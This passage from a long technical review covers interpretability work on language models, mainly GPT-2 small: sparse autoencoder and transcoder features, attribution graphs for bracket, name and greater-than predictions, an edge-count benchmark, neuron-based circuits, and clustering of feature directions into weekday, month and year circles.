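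An earlier study, *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024), tested whether features separate related facts. GPT-2 represents Toronto as being in both Canada and North America. If some features represent only the country, setting them to their values for Tokyo should change the country to Japan without changing the continent. Chaudhary and Geiger used 40 cities, trained a mask to select the best features for each swap, and averaged the accuracy on the two facts. The table shows the scores for swapping the country.

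| Units that the mask could select | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for this task | 94 | 94 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI's SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom's SAE | 43 | 64 |
| Two SAEs from Apollo Research | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 |

The trained directions show that GPT-2 stores the two facts separately enough to change one without the other. No SAE separated them nearly as well, and only OpenAI's matched the neurons. Bloom's score at layer 1 is worse than it looks, because an unchanged GPT-2 would always get the continent right and so score at least 50.

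Reconstruction error probably explains part of the low score. When the reconstruction from Bloom's SAE replaced the real stream, GPT-2 kept only about half of its knowledge of these cities at layer 1, and roughly 80% at layer 5. Udell's ablation method avoids that loss, so these numbers may underestimate his nodes. But OpenAI's SAE kept 95% of the knowledge at layer 1 and still separated the facts no better than neurons did. A node whose top examples are all French cities may therefore encode the continent as well as the country, and an edge from it could reflect either.

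## Do the graphs explain why GPT-2 predicts a token?

When Udell removed the features on the bracket path, GPT-2 stopped predicting ")". The prediction therefore depends on those features, but the test doesn't show how GPT-2 found the open bracket or how the features turn that information into a prediction.

Udell's group later set itself the harder goal of explaining a whole forward pass as a concrete algorithm, with SAE features as its basic terms. They applied their gradient method to five prompts and judged that it had failed.

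### Five prompts

For each prompt, the group took the feature that ranked highest as an immediate cause of the output. They interpreted it by the tokens it promoted most in that forward pass.

| Prompt | GPT-2's top prediction | What the top feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| "Copyright (C" | ")", 82% | Closing brackets and forms of "be" |
| "The biggest name in basketball is Michael" | "Jordan", 81% | Surnames of various Michaels |
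| "Make America Great" | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| "To be or not to be, that is the" | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| "Good morning starshine, the Earth says" | "hello", 9% | Code |

The group counted only the ")" and "question" features as matching the prediction. They traced each of these back one more step, to the feature with the strongest edge in each upstream sublayer. For ")", two of these three features had no clear meaning and the third was about casual exclamations. The result for "question" was the same, and two of its three features had also appeared for ")".

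The group argues that in a good explanation, every node adds something as one traces the graph back from the output. If the last node doesn't make sense, the earlier nodes can't help, because they affect the output only through the later ones. The group concedes that ablating a readable path has sensible effects, and that a graph often contains an informative node. But they object that the graphs don't explain why GPT-2 writes what it does into the residual stream. They conclude that SAEs trained on one layer at a time can't be combined into full explanations, and that features spanning several layers are probably necessary.

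This is a strong conclusion to draw from five prompts, one algorithm and one top feature per prompt. Two matches out of five are compatible with a true match rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

The count is also rather strict. The derivative of the loss compares the target token with each alternative, weighted by the alternative's probability. After "Make America Great", the main alternative to "Again" is the lowercase "again", which has more than half of the remaining probability. A feature that favours capitalised words helps distinguish the two, so it's a sensible top node even though it doesn't identify the slogan.

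The surname feature could likewise be half of a good explanation. Suppose it adds 3 to the logits of "Jordan", "Jackson" and "Tyson", and another feature adds 2 to the names of basketball players. "Jordan" is then about seven times as likely as "Jackson", although neither feature singles it out. The argument about the last node only works if that node accounts for most of the effect. About 60 features are active per token at layer 11, and the group doesn't report that node's share. The ranking uses absolute values, so the top feature could even make the predicted token less likely.

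None of this solves the problem with the upstream features, which seems to me more serious. A feature that ranks highest for both ")" and "question" can't be what distinguishes the two. This may be partly because the group compared each activation with zero, so a feature that is active on nearly every text can get a high score. Comparing "Copyright (C" with "Copyright C", as *Sparse Feature Circuits* does with its paired sentences, would give such a feature a score near zero. The group's result therefore counts against this way of building graphs from SAEs, but it doesn't show that every graph built from single-layer features must fail.

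### A bracket counter in GPT-2

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also used single-layer dictionaries on GPT-2 small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, but their nodes describe what each attention layer and MLP adds to the residual stream, rather than the stream itself. For the MLPs, they trained transcoders, which have the same form and loss as an SAE but learn to predict the MLP's output from its input.

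An earlier feature $i$ contributes its activation times $w_j \cdot d_i$ to the input of transcoder feature $j$, where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of $i$ and $w_j$ is the encoder direction of $j$. If the activation is 5 and the dot product is 0.6, the contribution is 3 on every text, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation. The strength of an edge through the real MLP is not fixed in this way, because it depends on which neurons are active.

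Ge and colleagues handle attention in two steps. They first treat the attention weights as fixed, which makes each feature's contribution to later tokens linear. They then explain the weights as a sum over pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to. Udell's graphs have no equivalent of the second step.

Their clearest example is a feature in the output of layer 1's attention that fires on tokens inside square brackets, more strongly at deeper nesting. They traced it on strings such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". An open-bracket feature from the layer-0 MLP raises the in-bracket feature's activation, and a closing-bracket feature from the same MLP lowers it. On average, 83.8% of the increase passes through a single attention head, which attends to brackets regardless of the current token.

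Leaving out smaller terms, one can write this as

$$\text{in-bracket}_t \approx \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \le t} A_{tj}\,\big(k_{\text{open}}\, f^{\text{open}}_j - k_{\text{close}}\, f^{\text{close}}_j\big)\Big)$$

where $A_{tj}$ is the head's attention from token $t$ to token $j$, and the two constants $k$ come from the weights. The head keeps a running balance of open and closed brackets, in which nearby brackets count for more.

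For example, suppose the head at the token "3" puts attention of 0.2 on the outer "[", 0.3 on the inner "[" and 0.35 on "]". If each open bracket adds 10 times its attention weight and the closing bracket subtracts 10 times its own, the final value is 2 + 3 − 3.5 = 1.5. The open brackets contribute 5, which is 333% of that value. Ge and colleagues measured 314.2% at that token, compared with 104.1% at the "1"s and 102.6% at "2", where no bracket has closed yet.

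The bracket path in *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* lacked this kind of mechanistic explanation. That path runs from layer 3 to layer 7, which suggested that layer 2 writes the bracket information. Ge and colleagues found their in-bracket features one layer earlier. The two results may be compatible, since Udell's filter could have dropped a weaker link at the start of the path, and the SAEs differ. Udell also studied round brackets, while Ge and colleagues traced a circuit for square ones, although they found a round-bracket feature in the same place.

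The two studies also cover different parts of the process. Ge and colleagues explain how a token comes to encode that it is inside a bracket, but they don't trace that feature any further. Udell shows that GPT-2 needs such information to predict ")", but not where it comes from. Connecting the two results would require tracing the round-bracket feature from layer 1 to the output and then ablating it.

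### From a feature to a predicted name

Ge and colleagues traced one prediction all the way to the output. GPT-2 predicts "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". This task is called indirect object identification, and Udell's group regarded it as the only natural behaviour of a language model that anyone had concretely explained before SAEs. That earlier explanation used whole attention heads as its units.

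To find the relevant features, Ge and colleagues use hierarchical attribution. They calculate attribution scores backwards from the output and remove a feature as soon as its score falls below a threshold, so it no longer adds to the scores of earlier features. On 20 examples of this task, at every graph size they tried, this recovered more of the correct logit than removing weak features at the end. Within the final graph, the contributions of the starting nodes add up exactly to the output value. Their sum therefore measures how much the graph accounts for without an ablation, which could set off backup mechanisms.

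Their account of the prediction goes roughly as follows:

1. A feature marks "Mary" as the second item in a pair, because the word before it is "and".
2. The second "John" activates a feature that recalls what followed the first "John", namely "and".
3. At the last token, "to", another feature uses this information to look for the name after "and".
4. An attention head finds "Mary" and copies the name to the last position.

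If the sentence starts with "When Mary and John" instead, the answer is still "Mary" and the same attention heads take part, but GPT-2 uses different features. "Mary" now activates a feature for the text's main person or object, and the last token attends to that feature. The head-level explanation did not distinguish between the two sentences.

This is close to the short algorithm that Udell's group wanted, and Ge and colleagues got it from single-layer dictionaries. But it is only a partial counterexample, because they already knew which heads were involved, call their interpretation "non-rigorous", and acknowledge it may not generalise beyond the inputs they studied.

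They also removed all reconstruction errors from the graph because nobody can interpret them. Removing the errors matters less for the bracket circuit, where the layer-0 transcoder explains 94% of the variance in the MLP's output and the layer-1 attention SAE explains 82%. The transcoders for layers 4 to 8 explain about 73–74%, so a graph that runs through the whole model leaves out more of what GPT-2 does.

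### Features that write to several layers

In 2025, Anthropic introduced cross-layer transcoders. Each feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstructed output of MLP $\ell$ is the sum of the contributions from all layers up to $\ell$:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell} f_k$$

Here $f_k$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, and each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix $W^{k \to \ell}$.

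Suppose the MLPs of layers 3, 4 and 5 all strengthen the same bracket information. Ordinary transcoders would represent this as a chain of three features, but a cross-layer transcoder can use one feature in layer 3 that writes to all three outputs. This simplifies the graph but may hide steps in GPT-2's computation, because training rewards the transcoder for reproducing the MLPs' outputs, whether or not it computes them in the same stages.

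Anthropic used these features to build attribution graphs. Each graph covers one prompt, and its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the likely next tokens. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains how the edges work. Freezing the attention weights and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at their values on that prompt makes the input to every feature a linear function of the earlier nodes, so a backward pass gives each direct effect exactly. Because the graph includes the reconstruction errors, its nodes together still add up to the real model's computation.

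A graph built with attention frozen can show that information moved from "(" to the last token, but not why the last token attended to "(". Hanna and colleagues note that such graphs often miss the features relevant to attention. Ge and colleagues avoided this problem by attributing the attention scores too. Hanna and colleagues also warn that a graph may leave out important mechanisms if much of its flow starts at error nodes.

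Udell's group pointed to Anthropic's account of how its model Claude adds two-digit numbers as an explanation that meets their standard. They inferred that the cross-layer features were the reason. But Anthropic also studied a much more capable model, used transcoders instead of SAEs, included the errors, and grouped similar features by hand. Replacing residual-stream features with MLP features by itself removes many of the chains in Udell's graphs, because an edge can skip the layers that only carry information forward.

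Hanna and colleagues provide some evidence that cross-layer features aren't always necessary. They gave Gemma-2-2B the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which the model continues with the word for basketball. They found separate features for basketball and for Spanish using ordinary transcoders, one per layer. When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their normal activation, the model continued in English. They note that cross-layer transcoders usually give sparser graphs but are harder to train.

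Their library, also called circuit-tracer, makes such tests much easier. It builds a graph from a single prompt, displays it for labelling, and lets the user change features and rerun the model. It handles models with up to 14 billion parameters.

In one example, Gemma-2-2B has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph includes features for Texas, an intermediate step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Hanna and colleagues reversed these features and added the California features from a similar question about Oakland at ten times their original strength. The top prediction changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This is consistent with the model using the state as an intermediate step, though activations that large are well outside the normal range.

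Hanna and colleagues list ready-to-use transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, but not for GPT-2. The library also accepts transcoders that users train themselves, so it could build a graph for "Copyright (C" if someone supplied a compatible set.

### Greater-than in GPT-2

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, is the most direct test of cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. It uses a task whose mechanism was already partly known. After "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", a sensible continuation is a two-digit number greater than 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had found MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that together suppress the years before the starting year and promote the years after it.

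Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in total, on 100 million tokens. It had an average of 79 active features and a token accuracy of 59%. This apparently means that when the transcoder replaces GPT-2's MLPs, the prediction stays the same on 59% of tokens and changes on about two in five. The attribution graph avoids this problem by adding the transcoder's errors back, but it then contains parts that nobody can interpret.

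Goodfire built the graph from the 1711 prompt, selected the features with the strongest effects on the ten most likely tokens, and checked how each feature behaved for about 100 other starting years. Many were relevant to the task, but they don't add up to a clean comparison:

- Feature 425104, the strongest contributor to "18", fires before later years in texts full of dates, including one in Roman numerals. In the test prompts, it promotes large numbers almost regardless of the starting year.
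- Feature 461858 has an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14, and promotes numbers from about 10 to 30.
- Feature 349410 has an effect only when the starting year is 11. It looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison.
- Feature 402486 promotes small numbers, which is mostly the wrong direction for this task, yet it ranked 14th of 137.
- Feature 399423 promotes even numbers after odd starting years. In ordinary text, it fires before the second half of contrasting pairs, such as "pros and cons".

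Goodfire was puzzled that feature 425104 would promote 62 even after a starting year of 90. This largely follows from how the scores work. A feature's score for a token is its activation times a fixed number:

$$\text{score}(f, t) = a_f \sum_{i \ge \ell} d_f^{(i)} \cdot u_t$$

Here $d_f^{(i)}$ is the direction that feature $f$, which reads at layer $\ell$, writes to layer $i$, and $u_t$ is the unembedding direction of token $t$. The starting year can change only $a_f$, which multiplies all the scores by the same factor. A feature that promotes 62 after 1711 must also promote it after 1790 if it is active there. No single feature can compute "greater than the starting year" in general, so GPT-2 needs several features that are active for different starting years. A feature limited to the range from 6 to 14 is roughly what one would expect.

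That still doesn't explain why some features are so narrow, or what the parity feature contributes. The narrow features may reflect how GPT-2 works, or the transcoder's sparsity penalty may have divided a smoother computation into special cases. Goodfire calls its features less clean than the neurons from the earlier work, and suggests that selecting them on several prompts instead of one might remove some distractors. Its evidence is attribution scores and example texts. A more direct test would be to ablate the narrow features and check whether GPT-2 starts to predict years before 1711.

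This gives Udell's group less support than Anthropic's results did. On their own test model, cross-layer features were easier to relate to the prediction than most SAE features in the five-prompt experiment, but they didn't produce a complete algorithm either.

### How many links does a graph need?

A graph may also be hard to read because the SAEs create unnecessary links. For example, if the next SAE splits a plural-noun feature into three, the graph needs three edges instead of one.

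Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) propose a benchmark for this in *SCALAR*. They use integrated gradients to estimate the importance of every edge between two SAEs, keep only the strongest $n$ edges, and measure how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. The absolute score is the area under the curve of this distance (the KL divergence) plotted against $n$, so a low score means that a small number of edges is enough to preserve the predictions. The relative score is this area divided by the number of possible edges.

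They also designed Staircase SAEs to reduce duplication. All layers share one dictionary, but each layer can use only its own features and those of earlier layers. For example, layer 1 might use features 1 to 1,000, and layer 2 features 1 to 2,000. A later SAE can then reuse the existing plural-noun feature instead of learning a new one. Each layer has its own biases, so it can switch off earlier features it doesn't need. In a toy model with 216,000 parameters, 55–75% of the active features at a given layer came from earlier layers.

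Fillingham and colleagues report that Staircase SAEs improve the relative score on GPT-2 small by 38.7% over standard SAEs. The improvement looks different in the raw scores, which are in units of 100,000.

| SAEs around the MLP of | Standard, absolute | Staircase, absolute | Staircase, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 32.4 |
| Layer 6 | 82.5 | 89.7 | 44.9 |
| Layer 11 | 66.2 | 103.0 | 51.5 |

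In these units, the standard SAEs' relative scores equal their absolute ones. The Staircase SAEs' relative scores are their absolute ones divided by two, because a Staircase pair has twice as many possible edges. That division accounts for the whole improvement. In absolute terms, the Staircase SAEs did worse at all three layers, by 22.6% overall. Fillingham and colleagues acknowledge that adding inactive features can inflate the relative measure, and that the absolute one can favour small but densely connected dictionaries. But someone who has to read a graph cares about how many edges it actually contains, and by that standard Staircase SAEs didn't simplify GPT-2's graphs in this test, which used only three prompts and a few graph sizes.

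The absolute scores also suggest that the graphs have to be large. The test curves for GPT-2 end at a million edges, so an area of 6.13 million under the layer 1 curve means an average KL divergence of about 6. If the curve falls steadily, the divergence is at least that high with 10,000 edges, so GPT-2's predictions have largely broken down. This is less of a problem for graphs like Udell's, because the benchmark uses the same edges for every text, while a graph for one prompt needs only the edges that are active on it. But a general graph of how SAE features connect through even one MLP would apparently need far more edges than anyone could read.

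In a blind comparison of 1,000 features of each type from layer 7, human judges had no clear preference. They chose the standard feature 348 times and the Staircase feature 342 times, and were indifferent in the other 310 cases. So sharing a dictionary between layers doesn't seem to make individual features harder to interpret.

### Do circuits need SAE features at all?

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenges the assumption behind all these methods that neurons are a poor basis for circuits. Its main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small. On the subject-verb agreement benchmark, circuits made of the units inside the MLPs were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the MLPs' outputs, which the earlier comparison used as its "neurons". A better attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap to SAE features,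 and about 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The paper reports supporting results for two Gemma models.

It also reuses the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The automatic search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of these groups changed the model's top prediction. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

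Neurons also need no extra training, and because they are part of the model, they leave no reconstruction error. If neurons work this well in general, SAEs and transcoders are worth training only if they are easier to interpret or reveal structure that neurons don't. The paper recommends comparing new dictionary methods with MLP neurons, a comparison that recent circuit studies have mostly left out.

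It isn't clear how far this applies to GPT-2. The paper suggests that newer MLP designs may have made neurons sparser, and GPT-2's MLPs predate them. But researchers first found the greater-than mechanism in GPT-2's neurons, and in Goodfire's comparison, those neurons looked cleaner than the transcoder features.

Neurons also can't replace every kind of SAE feature. The residual stream has no neurons, so when attention writes "inside a bracket" into the stream, as with the bracket counter in layer 1, a neuron circuit has no natural node for this information. Neuron circuits aren't necessarily easy to read either. The paper's account of the Dallas question relied on 23 neurons chosen by hand from 257, and the paper lists better ways of clustering neurons as one of the main things still missing.

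## What appears when features are grouped by direction?

The circuit for the Dallas question became readable only after researchers had sorted 23 neurons into six groups by hand. Several teams have used algorithms to group SAE features instead. The kind of algorithm that needs the least computation compares the decoder directions of all the features in one layer and clusters those with high cosine similarity. One of Bloom's dictionaries contains about 302 million pairs of features, but comparing them requires only the SAE's weights. Features that point the same way have nearly the same effect on the reconstruction, so they plausibly also have related meanings.

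### Two clustering algorithms

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, describe a very simple method:

1. Treat every feature as a node, and connect each pair with an edge whose weight is the cosine of their decoder directions.
2. Delete all edges with a weight below a threshold T.
3. Features that the remaining edges still connect, directly or through other features, form a cluster. (Graph theory calls this a connected component.)

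Indirect connections can put two features in the same cluster even when their directions are not similar. For example, three directions might lie in a plane at 0°, 40° and 80°, with T set to 0.5. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.77, so both pairs have an edge. The outer two have a cosine of only 0.17, but they are in the same cluster because each has an edge to the middle one. If T is too low, such chains merge most of the dictionary into one cluster, and if it is too high, every feature is in its own cluster.

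Engels and colleagues ran a variant of this on Mistral 7B, a larger open model, keeping only the edges from each feature to its two nearest neighbours. A cluster of weekday features appeared only over a fairly wide range of intermediate thresholds. For GPT-2 small, they instead used spectral clustering, which assigns every feature to one of a fixed number of groups so that similarity between groups is low. They chose 1,000 groups, or about 25 features per group.

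HDBSCAN, a standard density-based algorithm, doesn't force every feature into a cluster. It works roughly as follows, with one minus the cosine as the distance:

1. For each feature, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. This is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones.
2. Redefine the distance between two features as the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and the two values from step 1.
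3. Start with all features connected, and gradually lower the maximum distance that a connection may span, so that the features separate into smaller and smaller groups.
4. When a piece below a minimum size breaks off, drop its members and let the rest continue as the same cluster. When both pieces are large enough, record two new clusters.
5. Keep the clusters that hold together over the widest range of distances, and label all other features "noise".

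Suppose features A and B are 0.2 apart, k is 3, and B's third-nearest neighbour is 0.6 away. Step 2 raises the distance between A and B to at least 0.6, so B probably drops out early. "Noise" therefore means that a feature has too few close neighbours, and such a feature can still have a clear meaning.

### What a UMAP picture shows

Researchers often display the result with UMAP, which turns the 768-dimensional directions into points on a flat map. UMAP connects each direction to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points so that connected ones are close together. A tight clump therefore suggests that its features are similar. But the axes have no meaning, and the sizes of the clumps and the gaps between them are unreliable.

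Projecting features from 768 dimensions onto a plane unavoidably distorts some distances. A hundred directions can all be equally far from one another in 768 dimensions, but at most three points can be on a plane. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows an example from Gemma-2-2B in which two features about music albums are nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP map distorts their closeness.

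This matters most when someone clusters the map instead of the original directions. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* did this for an SAE with 49,152 features. HDBSCAN found a cluster of features for individual years but none for weekdays or months, and the main axes of most other clusters had no readable meaning. The post suggests that its clustering approach may be bad. Other studies found weekday clusters in layers 5 and 7 using the full directions, so the flattening could well be responsible.

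### HDBSCAN on GPT-2 small

*HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, an informal post by Team Steer, applied HDBSCAN to the decoder directions of Bloom's SAEs and displayed the results with UMAP. For maps covering all the layers, the team set both the minimum cluster size and k to 3.

At most about 35% of a layer's features fell into clusters (about 8,600 features, in layer 4). With some settings, more than 90% of the last layer's features were classed as noise, as were more than 90% in every layer of Gemma-2-2B. The team had hoped the noise category would isolate broken features, such as the many that fire on the start-of-text token, but it can't do that when it contains most of the dictionary.

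The high share of noise in Gemma is consistent with measurements in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025). In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma, features were closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but few were nearly identical to them. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97.

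Team Steer also noticed that the GPT-2 maps look similar within blocks of layers, such as layers 1 to 3 and layers 4 to 6, even though the SAEs were trained separately. However, the team judged this similarity by eye, and the maps omit everything HDBSCAN classified as noise.

The post describes four clusters in detail:

| Layer | Cluster | Features | What they respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 888 | 17 | Compass directions |
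| 5 | 496 | 5 | The word "side" |
| 5 | 1296 | 8 | Days of the week, and "Yesterday" |
| 8 | 435 | 11 | Cooking |

### How much of this is meaning?

The five features in the "side" cluster mostly have a word in common. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the labels, described one as sides of an argument and another as dominance in a competition. The features apparently distinguish senses of "side", and HDBSCAN grouped them because their directions all still encode the word itself. A similar cluster contains features for "points", whether in a score, a percentage or a direction. Someone looking for clusters of related concepts would consider these groups mistakes, but they would be useful for finding all the senses of a word.

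The compass cluster contains both variants of the same word and different words used in similar ways. It has four features for north, four for south, three for east, five for west and one for northeast. Many of these are variants, such as the four for north, which cover "north", "northern" and their capitalised versions. But GPT-2 processes tokens, not letters, so spelling alone can't explain why "north" is close to "west". The model must have learned that people use these words in similar ways.

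However, the layer-0 SAE reads only the embeddings, so this cluster reflects the vocabulary rather than a computation. The team suggests that the cluster may be one interpretable feature spread over several SAE features. That makes sense for "northern" and "Northern", but less so for north and south, which are opposites.

The weekday cluster is better evidence of meaning, because the names of the seven days are different tokens. It also includes "yesterday", which isn't the name of a day but can replace one in sentences like "The company said Monday", so similar use seems to explain the cluster better than a shared category does.

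Cluster 435 in layer 8 is the most interesting. Six of its eleven feature labels mention food, such as olive oil, baking times and a "sesame seed pie". Two others mention punctuation or special characters, and the remaining three mention numerical values, spatial relationships and making adjustments. The label written for the whole cluster describes culinary processes and ingredients. If the punctuation features fire on punctuation in recipes, the cluster reflects a context that the individual labels leave out, and shared words can't explain the grouping.

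Alternatively, the six obvious cooking features may have determined the group's label, and the other five may be there for another reason. One could check by testing whether the label "punctuation in recipes" predicts the activations of feature 8/10877 better than "punctuation" does. The post doesn't report such a test.

The team chose these clusters because they were interesting, and the post does not report how typical they are. Cluster numbers in layer 5 go up to at least 1296, but the post describes only three clusters from that layer. To estimate how many clusters have a theme, someone would need to label a random sample of them and, for comparison, random groups of features of the same size, since a language model can usually find something in common between any five texts.

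Cho and colleagues define a clustering ratio, which divides the average cosine similarity among a layer's single-word features by the average among its other features. A value above 1 means that the single-word features are packed more tightly. If the ratio were high in a layer of GPT-2, one would expect HDBSCAN to find mostly word clusters there.

### Why a circle becomes a cluster

Clusters can also reveal something that no single feature represents. Engels and colleagues used clustering to search for concepts that need a plane or a larger space in the residual stream, instead of the single line usually assumed for each concept.

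Not every pair of related features qualifies. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if a rotation of its axes splits it in one of two ways:

- It is separable if the two coordinates are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude might be an example, since they can just as well be two features.
- It is a mixture if it consists of parts that are never active together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions. Their example is a feature for dog breeds in which each breed has its own axis.

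A circle is neither. Knowing a point's horizontal coordinate narrows its vertical coordinate to two values, and rotating the axes doesn't change this.

An SAE could reconstruct a circle with a few directions, but its sparsity penalty favours using many. Suppose a point lies at distance 1 from the origin, halfway between two perpendicular directions. Reconstructing it from those two directions takes activations of 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total, while a single direction pointing at it needs an activation of only 1. The SAE therefore tends to spread directions around the circle. With twelve evenly spaced directions, neighbours have a cosine of 0.87, so chaining, which looked like a defect earlier, lets the threshold graph connect the whole circle even though directions on opposite sides have a cosine of −1.

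Engels and colleagues tested this on artificial data containing two circles in perpendicular planes. They trained an SAE with 64 features, and spectral clustering correctly separated the features of the two planes. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, later proved part of the argument for an idealised SAE with the standard penalty. They showed that adding another direction in the same space as a multi-dimensional feature can lower the loss, even if a few perpendicular directions can already reconstruct the feature exactly.

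But the cluster may still be hard to find by cosine. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) points out that features can share a plane while being almost perpendicular, and that features for separate parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. The paper tested the top three features for each of colours, days and temperature in Llama 3.1 8B. Decoder cosine failed to sort these nine features into their three groups, but some measures of joint firing succeeded. This is a small sample from a model other than GPT-2, but it means that a search by cosine can miss the kind of structure Engels and colleagues were looking for.

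An alternative is to cluster features by shared subspace. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an algorithm like k-means, but it assigns each direction to the nearest low-dimensional subspace instead of the nearest of k centres. Two perpendicular directions can therefore belong to the same group.

### Two indices for irreducible features

To examine a cluster, Engels and colleagues run the SAE on many tokens and keep only the contribution of that cluster's features, ignoring tokens on which none of those features fire. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the points vary most. They look at the points in planes formed by two successive components.

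Real data never meet the definitions exactly, so they measure how close each plane comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates $a$ and $b$ that any rotation can achieve:

$$S(f) = \min I(a; b)$$

Mutual information is the number of bits of information that one coordinate provides about the other. Engels and colleagues estimate it at 1,000 angles, each time by counting points on a 40 × 40 grid. A low value means the feature is nearly separable.

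The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around some line:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

Here $v$ and $c$ define the line, and $\epsilon = 0.1$ sets the band's half-width as a fraction of the points' typical distance from the line. If many points lie along one line, the plane probably contains a one-dimensional feature that is often active on its own. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

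For the weekday cluster in GPT-2, Engels and colleagues report a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. Both are better than in typical clusters, but the mixture index isn't especially low. In their artificial examples, a likely mixture scored 0.64 and an irreducible feature scored 0.18. If the seven days were equally common and formed the corners of a regular heptagon, a narrow band could contain at most two of them, or 29% of the points, which is less than the measured 47.5%. So either some days are much more common than others, or many points are concentrated elsewhere in the plane.

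### Weekdays, months and years in GPT-2

Engels and colleagues looked by hand at about 500 of the 1,000 clusters from layer 7 of GPT-2 small and found three with a clear circular arrangement: the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century. The tokens appear around each circle in calendar order. The circle is usually in the second and third components, because the first represents intensity. Since the radius grows with intensity, they describe the full shape as a cone.

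The researchers averaged each index over several planes, then ranked all 1,000 clusters by the separability index times one minus the mixture index. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. A second way of combining the indices put weekdays 8th and years 12th but months only 105th. The indices can therefore help narrow a search, but the researchers had already found these three clusters by eye, and many clusters that ranked higher have no obvious interpretation. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and again found weekdays and months, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible.

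*Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* found that the order of the years extends to features that aren't about years. It took the first two principal components of the year features and measured the angle of other features in that plane. A feature for Saddam Hussein came before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which came before one for Donald Trump. These names share no tokens with the years, so their order is better evidence that direction reflects meaning than the "side" cluster is. The order has exceptions, such as "medieval" and "fascism", which landed at about the same date. The paper also labelled only a random selection of the features that a person could date.

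A circle doesn't require much understanding of the calendar. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the interval between them. January and February, for instance, co-occur about as often as June and July, relative to how common each month is. If this holds exactly, the principal components of simple word embeddings are sine and cosine waves over the calendar:

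$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi i}{12}\right)$$

Here $i$ is the number of the month. This pair of components forms a circle, and later pairs add higher-frequency waves. Karkada and colleagues observed the same circle in word embeddings trained only on pairs of nearby words in Wikipedia. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentions two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, such as those of musical chords.

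GPT-2's circles could therefore be a by-product of word statistics that the model never uses for calculation.

### Does a model calculate with the circle?

Engels and colleagues tested this with 49 weekday prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 month prompts, such as "Four months from January is". They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had the highest logit among the valid options.

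| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 does no better than chance at the calculation, so it can't be used to test GPT-2's circles. The causal evidence comes from the other two models.

For each layer, Engels and colleagues reduced the activations at the day or month token to their first five principal components and trained a linear probe to predict the day's or month's position on a circle from those components. They then replaced that position with the one for another day, for example Thursday instead of Monday, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. If the models use the circle, they should now answer "two days from Monday" with Saturday.

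In the early layers of both models, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five components, perhaps because the rest of the activation still contained information about the original day. The effect shrank around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token, after which changing the original position has little effect on the answer.

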